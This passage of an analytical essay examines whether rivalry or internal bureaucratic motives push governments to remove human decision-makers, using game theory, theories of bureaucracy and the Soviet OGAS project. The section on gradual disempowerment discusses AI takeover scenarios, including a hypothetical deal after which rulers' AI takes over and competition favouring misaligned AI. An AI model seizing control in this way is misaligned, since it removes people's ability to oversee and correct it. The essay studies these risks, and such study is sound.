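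| | B keeps the check | B removes the check |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the check** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A removes the check** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the states choose once, without seeing each other's choice. If B keeps its check, A gets 4 by removing its own and 3 by keeping it. If B removes its check, A gets 2 by removing its own and 1 by keeping it. The same holds for B, so each state does better by removing its check whatever the other does. Both therefore remove their checks and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

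The result can change if the states play repeatedly. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is close to 1 for a patient government that expects the contest to continue, and lower for one that is impatient or may soon lose office. Suppose each state keeps its check as long as the other does, but removes it for ever after a breach. A state that always keeps its check gets

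3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A state that removes it gets 4 once, and 2 in every later round:

4 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the check is at least as good as removing it if 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Governments that value the next round at least half as much as the present one can sustain the agreement without any authority above them.

This assumes that the other state notices a breach at once. If the breach goes unnoticed for two rounds, the cheating state gets 4 twice before its payoff falls to 2. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 1/2, so δ must be at least about 0.71. With *n* unnoticed rounds, the condition is δⁿ ≥ 1/2, which requires a δ of at least about 0.87 for five rounds and 0.93 for ten. If a round lasts a year and an otherwise patient government sees a 20% chance each year of losing power, its discount factor is 0.8. It will keep the agreement if its rival would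 discover cheating within three years, but not if discovery would take four.

### What verification would have to detect

Faster detection can therefore make up for impatience, but it is hard to verify that a state has kept a human check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts software with missiles, which inspectors under a Cold War treaty could tell apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement can establish how a military AI system will decide. The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer precedent. Its members have failed to agree on formal verification in decades of negotiation, partly because private firms as well as governments do the research and most of it also has peaceful uses. Software also changes faster than a laboratory and gives inspectors less to photograph.

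Even an inspector with full access to a command post could be misled. A state could give the officer at the console two seconds to approve each strike, and the inspector would find a human in the loop even though the officer had only nominal control. To prevent this, an agreement would have to specify how much time, information and authority the officer must have, and a state could change any of these soon after the inspector left.

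States do have a reason to want such an agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that each state might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control, even though it does not trust those humans. This fits the payoffs in the game, where a state gets 2 more if its rival keeps the check, whatever the state itself does.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt promises of this kind. They expect a voluntary halt to AI development to fail without verification, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work. They instead propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that seeks dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage the project. Their proposal concerns bids for dominance, not human checks in general, but the same threat could change the game. If sabotage cut the payoff for being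 the only state to remove the check from 4 to 2.5, a state whose rival kept its check would do better to keep its own. Rivalry would then give both states a reason to keep the check, provided that each trusted the other to keep it and could still detect a breach.

The game's conclusions depend on several other assumptions. If removing the check for one round brought permanent dominance, the rival could not retaliate, and the agreement would fail however patient the states were. Under permanent retaliation, a single false alarm would also end cooperation for good. The payoffs also assume that the benefits of removing the check outweigh the dangers. If each state that removed it instead ran a one-in-five risk of an accident that lowered its own payoff by 10, the average payoff from removing the check would fall by 2, to 2 if the rival kept its check and 0 if the rival removed it. Keeping the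 check would yield 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so both states would keep it even in a single round. Much of the dispute about rivalry is therefore about how much a state loses by keeping human checks and how dangerous it is to remove them.

### How often war tests an army

If military rivalry selects among states as markets select among firms, it does so much less often.

| | Competition between firms | Military rivalry between states |
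|---|---|---|
| Number of players | Often hundreds, with new ones entering | A few leading powers |
| Frequency of tests | Every sale | Major wars, often decades apart |
| Speed of feedback | Weeks or months, through sales and accounts | Years, with causes that are hard to separate |
| Cost of losing | The firm closes and its staff look for other work | Lives, territory or the government, though the state usually survives |

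If 5% of the 1,000 firms in an industry fail each year, those 50 failures are enough to change how the typical firm works, even if no manager understands why the others failed. If ten great powers each fought a major war once in 50 years, there would be at most one such war every five years on average, and fewer if several powers fought in the same one. The winner might owe its victory to geography, allies or numbers, so it would learn little about whether its human checks had helped or hurt.

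Military rivalry must therefore lead governments to automate mostly through fear of what would happen in a possible war. Defeat would be so damaging that this fear can be a powerful motive even if defeat is unlikely. But fear works differently from selection. A market can eliminate a firm whose owner never believed in automation, whereas fear of a rival affects only governments that feel it. Officials or arms makers can exaggerate the threat, and reliable information about the rival can reduce the fear.

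Scholars of military innovation disagree about what makes armies change in peacetime. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) draws on balance-of-power theory and organisation theory to compare France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, Posen found that civilian leaders largely drove innovation from the top. On this account, foreign threats change armies mainly by prompting politicians to intervene.

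In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen (1994) agrees that armed forces can respond to shifts in the international situation, but looks for the causes inside the services. Drawing mainly on American military policy between 1905 and 1960, he found that peacetime innovation came from analysis and the politics of promotion, and that it built important capabilities slowly but successfully. In wartime, confusion and urgent needs hindered innovation. According to a review of the book, tight budgets did not make innovation harder, and civilian leaders and better intelligence about likely enemies contributed little to it.

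If Posen is right, armies should automate faster when politicians see a growing threat, whereas Rosen's account implies that the pace depends more on officers' careers. An air force run by former pilots may hesitate to replace pilots until officers who built their careers on drones reach senior posts, which could take decades. The choice of cases may explain part of the disagreement, because France in the 1930s had a dangerous neighbour and the United States did not. Neither Posen nor Rosen studied a technology that a rival could copy as quickly as software.

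Smaller wars only partly replace the pressure that large ones exert. Diplomatic Courier's *Adaptation Under Fire*, a review of a book about how militaries change in wartime, says the US Department of Defense did not shift to a war footing in its recent conflicts. When a war tests some units while the rest of the organisation carries on as before, a general at headquarters has little reason to fear for the whole army.

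### Would leaders give up control?

Tom Davidson accepts that AI could concentrate power in a few hands, but doubts that rivalry would disempower the people at the top. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he asks how competition could remove Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies from control if AI is *aligned* (roughly, if it reliably does what the people it serves want). He thinks everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

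One of Davidson's reasons is that few states lead in AI. Because the same few states would keep dealing with each other, he expects a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation is stable and AI could help them reach agreement. Having fewer states does make monitoring easier, since two states have one relationship to monitor and ten have 45. But repetition is not enough if breaches stay hidden, a problem Davidson describes when he tries to build the best case for the opposing side. One country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of another's to confirm that it would keep a commitment. The second country would refuse, for fear that the inspecting AI would pass on what it learned.

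In the comments on Davidson's post, one of Kulveit's co-authors raised another obstacle, which is that even if all sides gain from cooperation, there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains. Unequal strength may make agreement harder. In the simulations in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma declined as power became more unequal. Davidson's argument from small numbers therefore depends on whether rivals can detect breaches and agree on terms.

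He also argues that leaders have strong personal reasons to keep control, and that truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose it. Kulveit replies that the person nominally in charge of a state is often more its servant than its master. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. If government AI serves the state as an institution, leaders may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves a president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

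Another commenter objected that British kings lost power through open challenges, not a quiet drift. Charles I was executed after losing a war with Parliament, and James II was deposed. Leaders who faced that sort of challenge would notice it. Davidson similarly asked why officeholders would not see the danger coming and change the AI's goals. The Chinese emperors Niu describes are a better precedent for Kulveit's point. They were formally sovereign, but their own administration cut them off from events, and an adviser that controls what a ruler sees can also hide the loss of control. The question is whether formal authority would still let leaders find out what their systems are doing and change it.

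Leaders may also care too little about the distant future for self-interest to make them protect human control. The co-author imagines rulers who accept a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over. As more rulers accept, the others face pressure to do the same, because they need power now to have any later. In the game, such rulers have a low discount factor, and if it is below 1/2, the agreement fails even when every breach is detected immediately.

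Davidson's last objection is that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI might be good. Kulveit's question about whom the AI serves applies here too, since an AI that faithfully serves a government may not serve its citizens. The co-author's main worry is that aligned systems may perform worse than others. Competition would then stop anyone from using them, even if developers knew how to build them. Davidson agrees that competition could push people to hand power to misaligned AI, and thinks this describes the danger better than Kulveit's account. Their disagreement is thus largely about how much performance is lost by making a system aligned. If an aligned system performs as well as any other, rivalry gives a state no reason to choose a misaligned one.

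The two sides are closer than they seem on whether people will keep making most decisions. Davidson expects that humans will eventually do almost none of the work or decision-making, and he welcomes this if AI is aligned. His objections give reasons to think that a president could keep control of the state, but no reason to think that the officers and officials below the president would keep their part in its decisions.

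## The view that those in charge want fewer human decision-makers even without rivals

A minister with no competitor or enemy may still prefer software to officials, who draw salaries, fall behind with their work, treat similar cases differently and sometimes ignore instructions. Kulveit and colleagues named efficiency and control as two such motives. Social scientists have studied these and several others for more than a century, mostly to explain why governments replaced personal judgement with written rules. Their explanations apply only partly to software, which can also replace the person who has to apply the rules.

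### Obedience and uniform decisions

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of why rulers want officials to behave like parts of a machine. His *Bureaucracy*, written shortly before the First World War and reprinted in *Theoretical Genealogies*, compares salaried officials with the local notables who once ran much of public administration as an unpaid sideline. Notables worked slowly, followed few fixed procedures and depended little on their superiors. Weber argues that a bureaucracy outperforms them as a machine outperforms hand production, and he counts strict subordination among its advantages, along with speed and precision.

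Weber wrote that the more bureaucracy is "dehumanized", the more perfectly it develops, meaning that officials keep love, hatred and other personal feelings out of their work. In the extreme case, a judge would become a machine that takes in documents and fees at the top and drops out a verdict at the bottom. Weber said people angrily rejected this image, perhaps because a consistently bureaucratic court would come close to it.

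Weber was not recommending such a court. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, explain that his model is an *ideal type*, a deliberately one-sided construct to compare real administrations against. It shows what a ruler could gain from machine-like officials, but not how many rulers wanted them. Weber also traced part of the demand for uniform decisions to citizens who insisted on equality before the law and hated privilege, though he thought that people without property often wanted a justice that took account of their circumstances.

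Economists analyze the problem of obedience with *principal-agent theory*, which studies cases where one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different aims and knows more about the work. *Agency loss* is what the principal loses when the agent makes decisions the principal would not want. The principal can reduce it with inspections, bonuses or threats, but these cost money and work badly when the principal cannot tell a good decision from a bad one. Replacing the agent with software removes the problem more directly, provided the software does what the principal wants.

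The economist Brad DeLong gives an extreme case of agency loss in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010). The Roman emperor Justinian worried that landlords were turning his soldiers into private enforcers, which took them away from the borders and undermined what he saw as justice in the countryside. Flavius Apion, a landlord whose men beat up his tenants, also headed Justinian's bureaucracy. The emperor would have had to restrain Apion through an administration that Apion ran.

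The tenants in that case would have gained from a more obedient administration, but in other cases the public gains from disobedience. If a superior wants every deadline enforced, a clerk who accepts a late form from someone who was in hospital causes an agency loss, but may serve the purpose of the law better than the superior does.

### Information that the centre can read

Superiors also depend on subordinates for knowledge. The political scientist James Scott calls a society *legible* when officials who do not know it personally can identify its people, places and property. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) gives the example of a road between two Connecticut towns. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work well for residents, but several nearby towns have their own Durham Road, so an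 ambulance dispatcher needs the state's name, Route 77.

A government without permanent surnames or land registers needs what Scott calls a "local tracker", someone who knows the area and agrees to help. The tracker can mislead an outsider who has no other source of information. Governments therefore introduced land registers, standard weights and permanent surnames. When Florence tried to record its population and wealth in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. The census failed, largely because Tuscans understood its purpose and were slow to cooperate.

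Standard records weaken local intermediaries and also give a computer what it needs to decide a case. But Scott's history shows governments shifting power from some people to others, not removing people from decisions altogether. A land register took power from the village elder who knew which family farmed which field and gave it to surveyors and tax officials. Software could in turn take that power from them, but whoever maintained the software would then know things the minister did not.

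Legibility can also mislead the people it serves. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with rows of identical trees that crews could count and manage by a few simple rules. Yields were good for nearly a century, then fell steeply because the soil was depleted. Scott thinks large capitalist firms simplify just as drastically, but their simplifications must be profitable. A state can keep an unprofitable one if it makes the country easier to tax or control.

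### Costs and queues

Cost creates pressure to remove humans from decisions even when those in charge trust their officials. When a recession brings more claims than a benefit office's budget covers, a backlog builds up however conscientiously the staff work. More staff would clear it, but they take months to train and the office has to keep paying them after the recession ends.

Weber observed that the telegraph and the press, by spreading news faster, put officials under steady pressure to react faster. He also pointed out that bureaucracy usually cost the treasury more than administration by unpaid notables had, even when it saved the public money by reducing delays and mistakes. Governments accepted the higher cost because they wanted more work done. Similarly, if software makes decisions cheap, a government may check every claim each month instead of once a year. An office could then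 employ as many people as before, but they would make a much smaller share of its decisions.

### Rules as a defence against suspicion

An official can more easily prove that a decision was fair if it came from a formula rather than judgement, because anyone with the same facts would have received the same answer. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* that professions adopt such formulas when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak politically to resist. Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) summarises him as saying that this explains the spread of quantitative methods better than any proof that they gave better results.

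Porter's cases differ mainly in how much power the profession had. When the British parliament looked for a way to identify unsound insurance companies in the nineteenth century, experienced actuaries testified that no fixed procedure could replace their judgement, and they had enough influence to resist. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which helped decide where to build dams and reservoirs, had to justify projects by showing that the benefits exceeded the costs. Teachers opposed standardised tests and lost. Doctors continued to use their own judgement in diagnosis, but regulators imposed objective measures for evaluating drugs.

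*In Numbers We Trust*, another review of the book, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a similar division within physics. Leading researchers in high-energy physics rely on personal knowledge and careful assessments of one another, while lower-status staff do the highly disciplined technical work. If Porter is right, we would expect governments to automate the decisions of benefit clerks before those of doctors or judges, even where the clerks' cases are no simpler. This prediction is hard to test because low-status staff also tend to handle the most routine cases, which are the easiest to automate.

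The pressure in these examples often comes from outside the institution, and its leaders may dislike it as much as their staff do. Using a formula also doesn't necessarily end the argument. When politicians and engineers could no longer argue openly about whether to build a dam, they fought over what the formula should count as a benefit, and the results shifted with political circumstances.

Suspicion of personal judgement can be justified. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview published by Triple Canopy, Porter concedes that people who decide by judgement may favour those close to them, which is especially bad for anyone seen as different. He thinks professional discretion can temper rules without replacing them. Software can build unfairness into the rule itself, as Polish auditors suspected of the scoring system for unemployed people. A minister who automates decisions to escape charges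 of bias may therefore face the same charge about the program.

### Keeping blame away from the top

Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* describes how governments try to avoid blame through the way they present their actions, design their organisations and choose standard routines. Officials can, for example, delegate an unpopular task to another body, or follow a protocol so closely that any fault appears to lie with the protocol. Automation lets a minister do both, because a supplier or technical unit builds the system and the system applies the same procedure to every case. The minister can then call a bad result a technical error.

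Hood thinks blame avoidance can sometimes be useful, because it can help to pin down responsibility. A program that records which rule led to a refusal may reveal more than a clerk's unrecorded hunch, but only if outsiders can see the record. Weber thought that bureaucracies always tend to hide their knowledge and actions from criticism, and an agency can keep software secret at least as easily as files. Blame avoidance therefore gives superiors a reason to automate mainly when claimants, courts and journalists cannot trace a decision to whoever commissioned the system.

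### Copying other institutions

An institution may also automate because respectable institutions are doing so. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), argue that the state and the professions have taken over from the competitive market as the main force making organisations more bureaucratic and more alike. They distinguish three processes, which might work as follows in a benefit office:

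- Coercive: the ministry that funds the office requires it to process claims digitally.
- Mimetic: the office's managers do not know how to reduce their queue, so they copy an office that others admire.
- Normative: the managers attended the same courses as managers elsewhere and learned there what a modern office looks like.

Copying can help an institution even if the copied method does not work. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations that adopt widely accepted structures gain legitimacy and resources and are more likely to survive. To protect these gains, they let their official structure differ from the work people actually do. A benefit office could publish an AI strategy and appoint someone to lead it while its clerks decide claims as before. Imitation therefore explains announcements and purchases better than it explains the removal of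 people from decisions.

Imitation can also keep humans in decisions. If the most admired agencies require an official to review every refusal, other agencies may copy that. Beckert (2010) argues in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that the mechanisms DiMaggio and Powell identified can make institutions diverge as well as converge. Imitation spreads whichever practice has prestige, so it can strengthen a pressure to automate that comes from elsewhere but is unlikely to create one by itself.

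### A model of the choice

A small model with invented numbers shows how several of these pressures combine. In it, a superior chooses whether an official or a machine will decide a certain type of case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Cost of the official per case | 20 |
| *d* | Probability that the official departs from the superior's wishes | 0.05 |
| *L* | The superior's loss from such a departure | 100 |
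| *m* | Cost of the machine per case | 1 |
| *e* | Probability that the machine errs | 0.1 |
| *H* | Harm done by an error | 500 |
| *s* | Share of that harm that the superior bears | 0 to 1 |

An official costs the superior *w* + *dL* per case on average, which is 20 + 0.05 × 100 = 25. The term *dL* is the expected agency loss. A machine costs *m* + *seH*, which is 1 + 50*s*. Replacing the official pays when

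*m* + *seH* < *w* + *dL*.

If the superior bears a tenth of the harm, the machine costs 6 and easily beats the official. If the superior bears all of it, the machine costs 51 and the official is much cheaper. The two cost the same when

*s* = (*w* + *dL* − *m*) / (*eH*) = 24/50 = 0.48.

No term in the model refers to a competitor. The superior's accountability decides the result, because appeals, compensation, press coverage and elections all raise *s*. A superior who bears less than 48% of the harm will choose the machine, even though it costs 51 per case once everyone's losses count and the official costs 25. (This treats the superior's loss from disobedience as a loss to society, which is wrong if the official was right to disobey.)

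Better machines weaken this protection. If the error rate falls from 10% to 4%, the machine costs 1 + 20 = 21 even for a superior who bears all the harm, which makes it less costly than the official at every level of accountability. The same is true at any error rate below 4.8%. Anyone who still wants to keep the official then needs a different argument, such as that people should have a say in these decisions even if a machine makes them more cheaply and with less harm.

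The model leaves out the cost of building the system. At *s* = 0.1, the machine saves 19 per case. If the machine costs 100,000 to introduce, an office with 1,000 cases a year needs more than five years to recover that, while an office with 10,000 cases needs about six months. A minister who expects to leave the post in three years has little reason to automate the small office.

This view also considers only the average rate of error. In 1,000 cases, officials depart from the superior's wishes about 50 times, probably for many different reasons, while a software fault can affect every claimant of a certain kind in the same way. According to Surfing Complexity, British actuaries made this objection to state-imposed rules of calculation, which they feared would produce "uniform errors". A minister can survive 50 unrelated complaints more easily than one scandal in which hundreds of people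 were harmed in the same way, and may keep officials for that reason. However, engineers can correct a software fault for everyone at once.

### Keeping a person to take the blame

Wanting to avoid blame can also give those in charge a reason to keep people involved. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little control over. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

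One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Yet the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline, and a presidential commission wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

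The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish does not deny it. She objects that a focus on their actions hid the choices of designers, managers and regulators. The case shows where blame fell after an accident, but not that anyone had employed the operators to take it, and Elish allows that a moral crumple zone can arise unintentionally.

In the model, a superior might deliberately create a role with only nominal control. Suppose the superior would bear 60% of the harm from an unsupervised machine. The machine would then cost the superior 1 + 30 = 31, so the superior would keep the official at 25. Now suppose that a clerk can approve the machine's decisions for 4 per case but has no time to find errors, and that blaming the clerk cuts the superior's share of the harm to 10%. The machine and the clerk together cost 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, so the superior chooses them over the official.

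Accountability therefore protects human judgement only if it extends to the person who chose the system. A law that requires a human signature and punishes whoever signs could make automation more attractive to the minister. The model also suggests that people will keep their posts but lose their influence in work where failures are conspicuous and the public expects to find a culprit. The public is more likely to look for one after a plane crash than when a benefit is slightly too low.

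### Whether the pressure stops below the top

The model applies only where a superior compares the cost of an official with the cost of a machine. An office manager can do this for clerks, a department head for office managers and a minister for department heads, but nobody is above the person at the top to do it. In a passage that Sager and Rosser quote, Weber notes that only the head of a bureaucracy holds the position by appropriation, election or designation as successor. The other officials are appointees, and a superior can dismiss some of them. Internal pressure should therefore not extend to presidents and party leaders, who have no reason to count their own choices as agency losses.

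It may weaken well before that point. A senior official's disobedience can harm a minister far more than a clerk's can, which raises *L*, but a minister can rarely specify in advance what a senior official should do, and an error could be disastrous. Senior officials also help choose what to automate, and Dunleavy's theory suggests that they will propose automating routine work before their own.

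Those at the top can lose control while keeping their posts and formal powers, such as signing bills. Weber thought that a political master, whether a monarch, a parliament or the people, is always a dilettante compared with trained officials. Replacing the officials with software does not make the master more expert. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law says.

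Obedience to an office also differs from loyalty to the person who holds it. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck spent years making his ministers entirely dependent on him. Weber writes that when Bismarck resigned, he was surprised to see them carry on as if someone had replaced a part in a machine. Weber also writes that an occupying enemy can keep an administration working by changing only the top officials. A leader who automates to get more obedient subordinates may likewise build something that obeys the next leader just as readily.

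The people who build and maintain the software are another limit. They become what Scott calls local trackers, because they know how the system decides and the leader does not. Automation might leave fewer people able to cause agency loss but let each of them cause much more. For example, it might replace 1,000 clerks, who could each bend the rules in a few cases, with 20 engineers who could each change the outcome of every case.

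### Whether budget pressure is market pressure at one remove

A defender of the market view could reply that the strongest of these motives, saving money, comes from the market, because governments depend on taxes from private business and borrow from lenders who can refuse them. Weber partly supports this reply. He wrote that the demand for fast, precise and unambiguous public administration in his day came mainly from the capitalist market economy, and that permanent bureaucracies need a steady income, which in modern states means taxes.

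But he also described large bureaucracies in ancient Egypt, imperial China and the Catholic Church, and attributed the Egyptian one to the need to manage water for the whole country. He thought that in most cases bureaucracy grew out of standing armies and the public finances that supported them, which suggests that rivalry between states mattered at least as much as markets. Scarcity also exists without markets. In a planned economy, someone employed to decide claims cannot also work in a factory, and a labour shortage was one reason Soviet leaders wanted Shchekino to manage with fewer workers.

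Markets can still change a public office's decision without threatening to close it, because they influence the prices in the comparison. Competition among software suppliers lowers *m*. Higher private-sector wages raise *w*, because public offices have to match them to keep their staff. If *w* rises from 20 to 30 in the model, the threshold for *s* rises from 0.48 to 0.68, and a superior who bore half the harm would switch to the machine.

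The decision to automate also depends on who keeps the savings. If the treasury takes back everything the office saves on salaries, the head of the office no longer gains from the difference between *w* and *m*, and compares only the blame for the machine's errors, 50*s*, with the agency loss of 5. The threshold for *s* falls from 0.48 to 0.1. The treasury, which gets the money and hears few of the complaints, has a much stronger reason to want the machine than the head of the office does. The threshold also falls to 0.1 if one counts all budget pressure as market pressure and removes it from the model. Most of the motive to automate then disappears in this example, but a superior who bears less than a tenth of the harm would still replace the official to get more obedient decisions.

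## Attempts to automate planned economies in the Soviet Union and Chile

For more than twenty years, Soviet scientists tried to move much of the country's economic planning from officials to computers. No domestic competitor was forcing the change, so their attempt shows how far rivalry with the United States and pressure from inside the state could advance automation without a market. The leadership approved the general idea several times and paid for thousands of computer systems, but it never completed the national network meant to connect them.

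### Kitov's proposal to the army

The idea began with Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer. In 1952, when the Soviet press was calling cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience, he found in a secret library a copy of *Cybernetics* by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. The book set out a science of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Mamali's (2017) review of *How Not to Network a Nation*, Kitov wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1959 to propose that computers help administer the economy. Khrushchev never saw the letter, but it reached Leonid Brezhnev, his eventual successor. Malinovsky writes in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* that the letter led to a resolution to speed up computer production.

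That autumn Kitov proposed a network of military computer centres that would also serve the economy. Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that planners could use the centres' spare peacetime capacity to solve economic problems. The army did not want to combine military and civilian work. Kitov's report also sharply criticised the Defence Ministry for neglecting computers, and he lost his post and his party membership. Malinovsky blames officials who feared losing power in a reorganisation. But an officer who attacked his own ministry could expect trouble whatever he proposed, so Kitov's dismissal is weak evidence of resistance to automation.

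In the mid-1960s, civilian economists asked the Defence Ministry to open the network it was building to economic use. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), an essay by the historian Slava Gerovitch, reproduces the military's reply. The military said that it received all the money it asked for while the economists received nothing, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any money.

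### Glushkov's plan for the whole economy

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, had better political support. In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister, told him to start work on a computerised system for managing the economy. Glushkov described the work in memoirs he dictated in January 1982, shortly before he died, which Malinovsky reproduces. He could visit any minister and sit in a corner watching him make decisions. In 1963 he went to at least 100 factories, mines, farms and other sites. He found that the statistical and planning agencies still used mechanical calculators from 1939.

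Glushkov's system later became known as OGAS, short for All-State Automated System. Kuteinikov (2011), in *The Project of an All-State Automated System for Managing the Soviet Economy*, reconstructs its history from declassified archives. Under the 1964 draft, enterprises would send figures to computer centres in large industrial cities, linked to a head centre in Moscow. Glushkov remembered the plan as having about 100 city centres and 20,000 smaller ones. The scientists insisted that a new state committee run the network.

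They expected automation to release up to a million people from accounting, statistics, planning and the supply system, and proposed to retrain them for production work. Displacing these workers was thus an explicit aim, and it suited a country short of labour.

Kuteinikov gives the cost of this first network as 5 billion roubles. Malinovsky reports that Glushkov estimated about 20 billion over 15 to 20 years, which may be higher because it covered more than the computer centres. Glushkov told Kosygin that OGAS would be harder to build than the space and nuclear weapons programmes combined. He calculated that it would start to pay for itself within five years and eventually at least double national output. Nobody could test these forecasts, and Glushkov needed to forecast large benefits to justify such a large request.

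### What the machines would have decided

Graham (2016), reviewing *How Not to Network a Nation*, describes the hope behind OGAS: that linked computers could manage a complex economy from the centre, which people in Moscow could not do. A two-product economy illustrates which parts of that work a computer could take over.

Suppose the government wants 80 tonnes of steel for bridges and 50 tonnes of coal for heating. Making a tonne of steel takes 0.5 tonnes of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of steel. If *s* and *c* are the total amounts of steel and coal to produce, then

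*s* = 80 + 0.2*c*

*c* = 50 + 0.5*s*

The solution is to produce 100 tonnes each of steel and coal. The mines use 20 tonnes of the steel and the steelworks uses 50 tonnes of the coal, which leaves 80 tonnes of steel for bridges and 50 tonnes of coal for heating. With 1,000 products, the table of requirements has a million entries, and planners with mechanical calculators could only roughly approximate the solution. A computer could replace the people who calculate the two production targets and those who assign coal to the steelworks. Somebody would still have to choose the 80 and the 50, because the equations don't determine how much the country needs bridges and heating.

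Glushkov seems to have left that choice to the party. In the introduction to *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), reprinted in part by e-flux, the historian Benjamin Peters writes that OGAS was to manage the flow of economic information under the guidance of the Politburo, the party's highest committee. Workers, managers and planners would collaborate with the system. Historians cannot establish the exact division of labour from the original economic plan, because a government commission removed that part of the proposal, officials burned it as secret, and Glushkov's institute was not allowed to keep a copy.

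The people between the Politburo and the factory floor had the most to lose from automated planning. Soviet managers bargained with ministries over targets and supplies, and hidden reserves made the targets easier to meet. If the director of the steelworks reports needing 0.6 tonnes of coal per tonne of steel instead of 0.5, the computer will plan for about 102 tonnes of steel and 111 of coal. The steelworks then receives 61 tonnes of coal, uses 51 and keeps 10. A network that tracked every delivery and stockpile might have exposed this hoarding. It would also have threatened the fixers, known as *tolkachi* or pushers, who obtained supplies outside the plan.

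Glushkov's ideas for control extended to individuals. He proposed that the state compile a file on every worker and replace paper money with electronic receipts. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, advised him to leave out the electronic money because it would only stir up controversy, and Glushkov did.

### Who wanted automation

The government added to the planners' overload in 1957, when it replaced its central industrial ministries with regional economic councils and broke established links between enterprises in different regions. Kuteinikov traces the idea of a national computer network to this reform, since computer centres could have coordinated the councils.

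Leaders also had reason to want better information. Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) says that lower-level officials distorted their reports to present a rosy picture. The economist Grigory Khanin, whose work Kuteinikov discusses, thought this distortion also explained some of the resistance to OGAS, because scientists with access to the data might have discovered how distorted the official statistics were.

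Rivalry with the United States added to the pressure. Soviet engineers had already used computers successfully in air and missile defence. Kuteinikov argues that the leadership increasingly saw new technology as a way to achieve the economic growth that the Cold War depended on. The party's 1961 programme promised wide use of computers in production, planning and management.

Americans took such promises seriously. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy, warned that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage by 1970. Kennedy had his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set up a panel of experts, who were much less worried. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant. Gerovitch thinks the CIA had mistaken the enthusiasm of Soviet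 scientists for government policy. Talk of automation in one state can alarm another even if neither has automated much.

### From refusal to compromise

The Soviet government rejected the scientists' draft in July 1965 and sent it for revision to the Central Statistical Administration, whose head, Vadim Starovsky, was one of the draft's firmest opponents. Glushkov recalled him arguing that Lenin had started the agency and that it was coping well enough. Starovsky had an interest in the outcome, because a network that gave others direct access to economic data would have ended his agency's special position.

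Some economists instead wanted enterprises to have more freedom and respond more to profit. P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, an abstract of an article by Gerovitch, lists liberal economists among the groups that promoted, criticised or reshaped the network plans. Kosygin, by then prime minister, began such a reform in 1965. It did not require billions for computers, and Moscow would have fewer choices to calculate to the extent that enterprises made their own.

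The reform also abolished the regional councils and restored several dozen central ministries, each with its own interests. The Central Statistical Administration now proposed a network based on its existing data-processing stations. Gosplan, the state planning committee, proposed computers for every ministry. Kuteinikov concludes that neither proposal would have automated the management of the economy.

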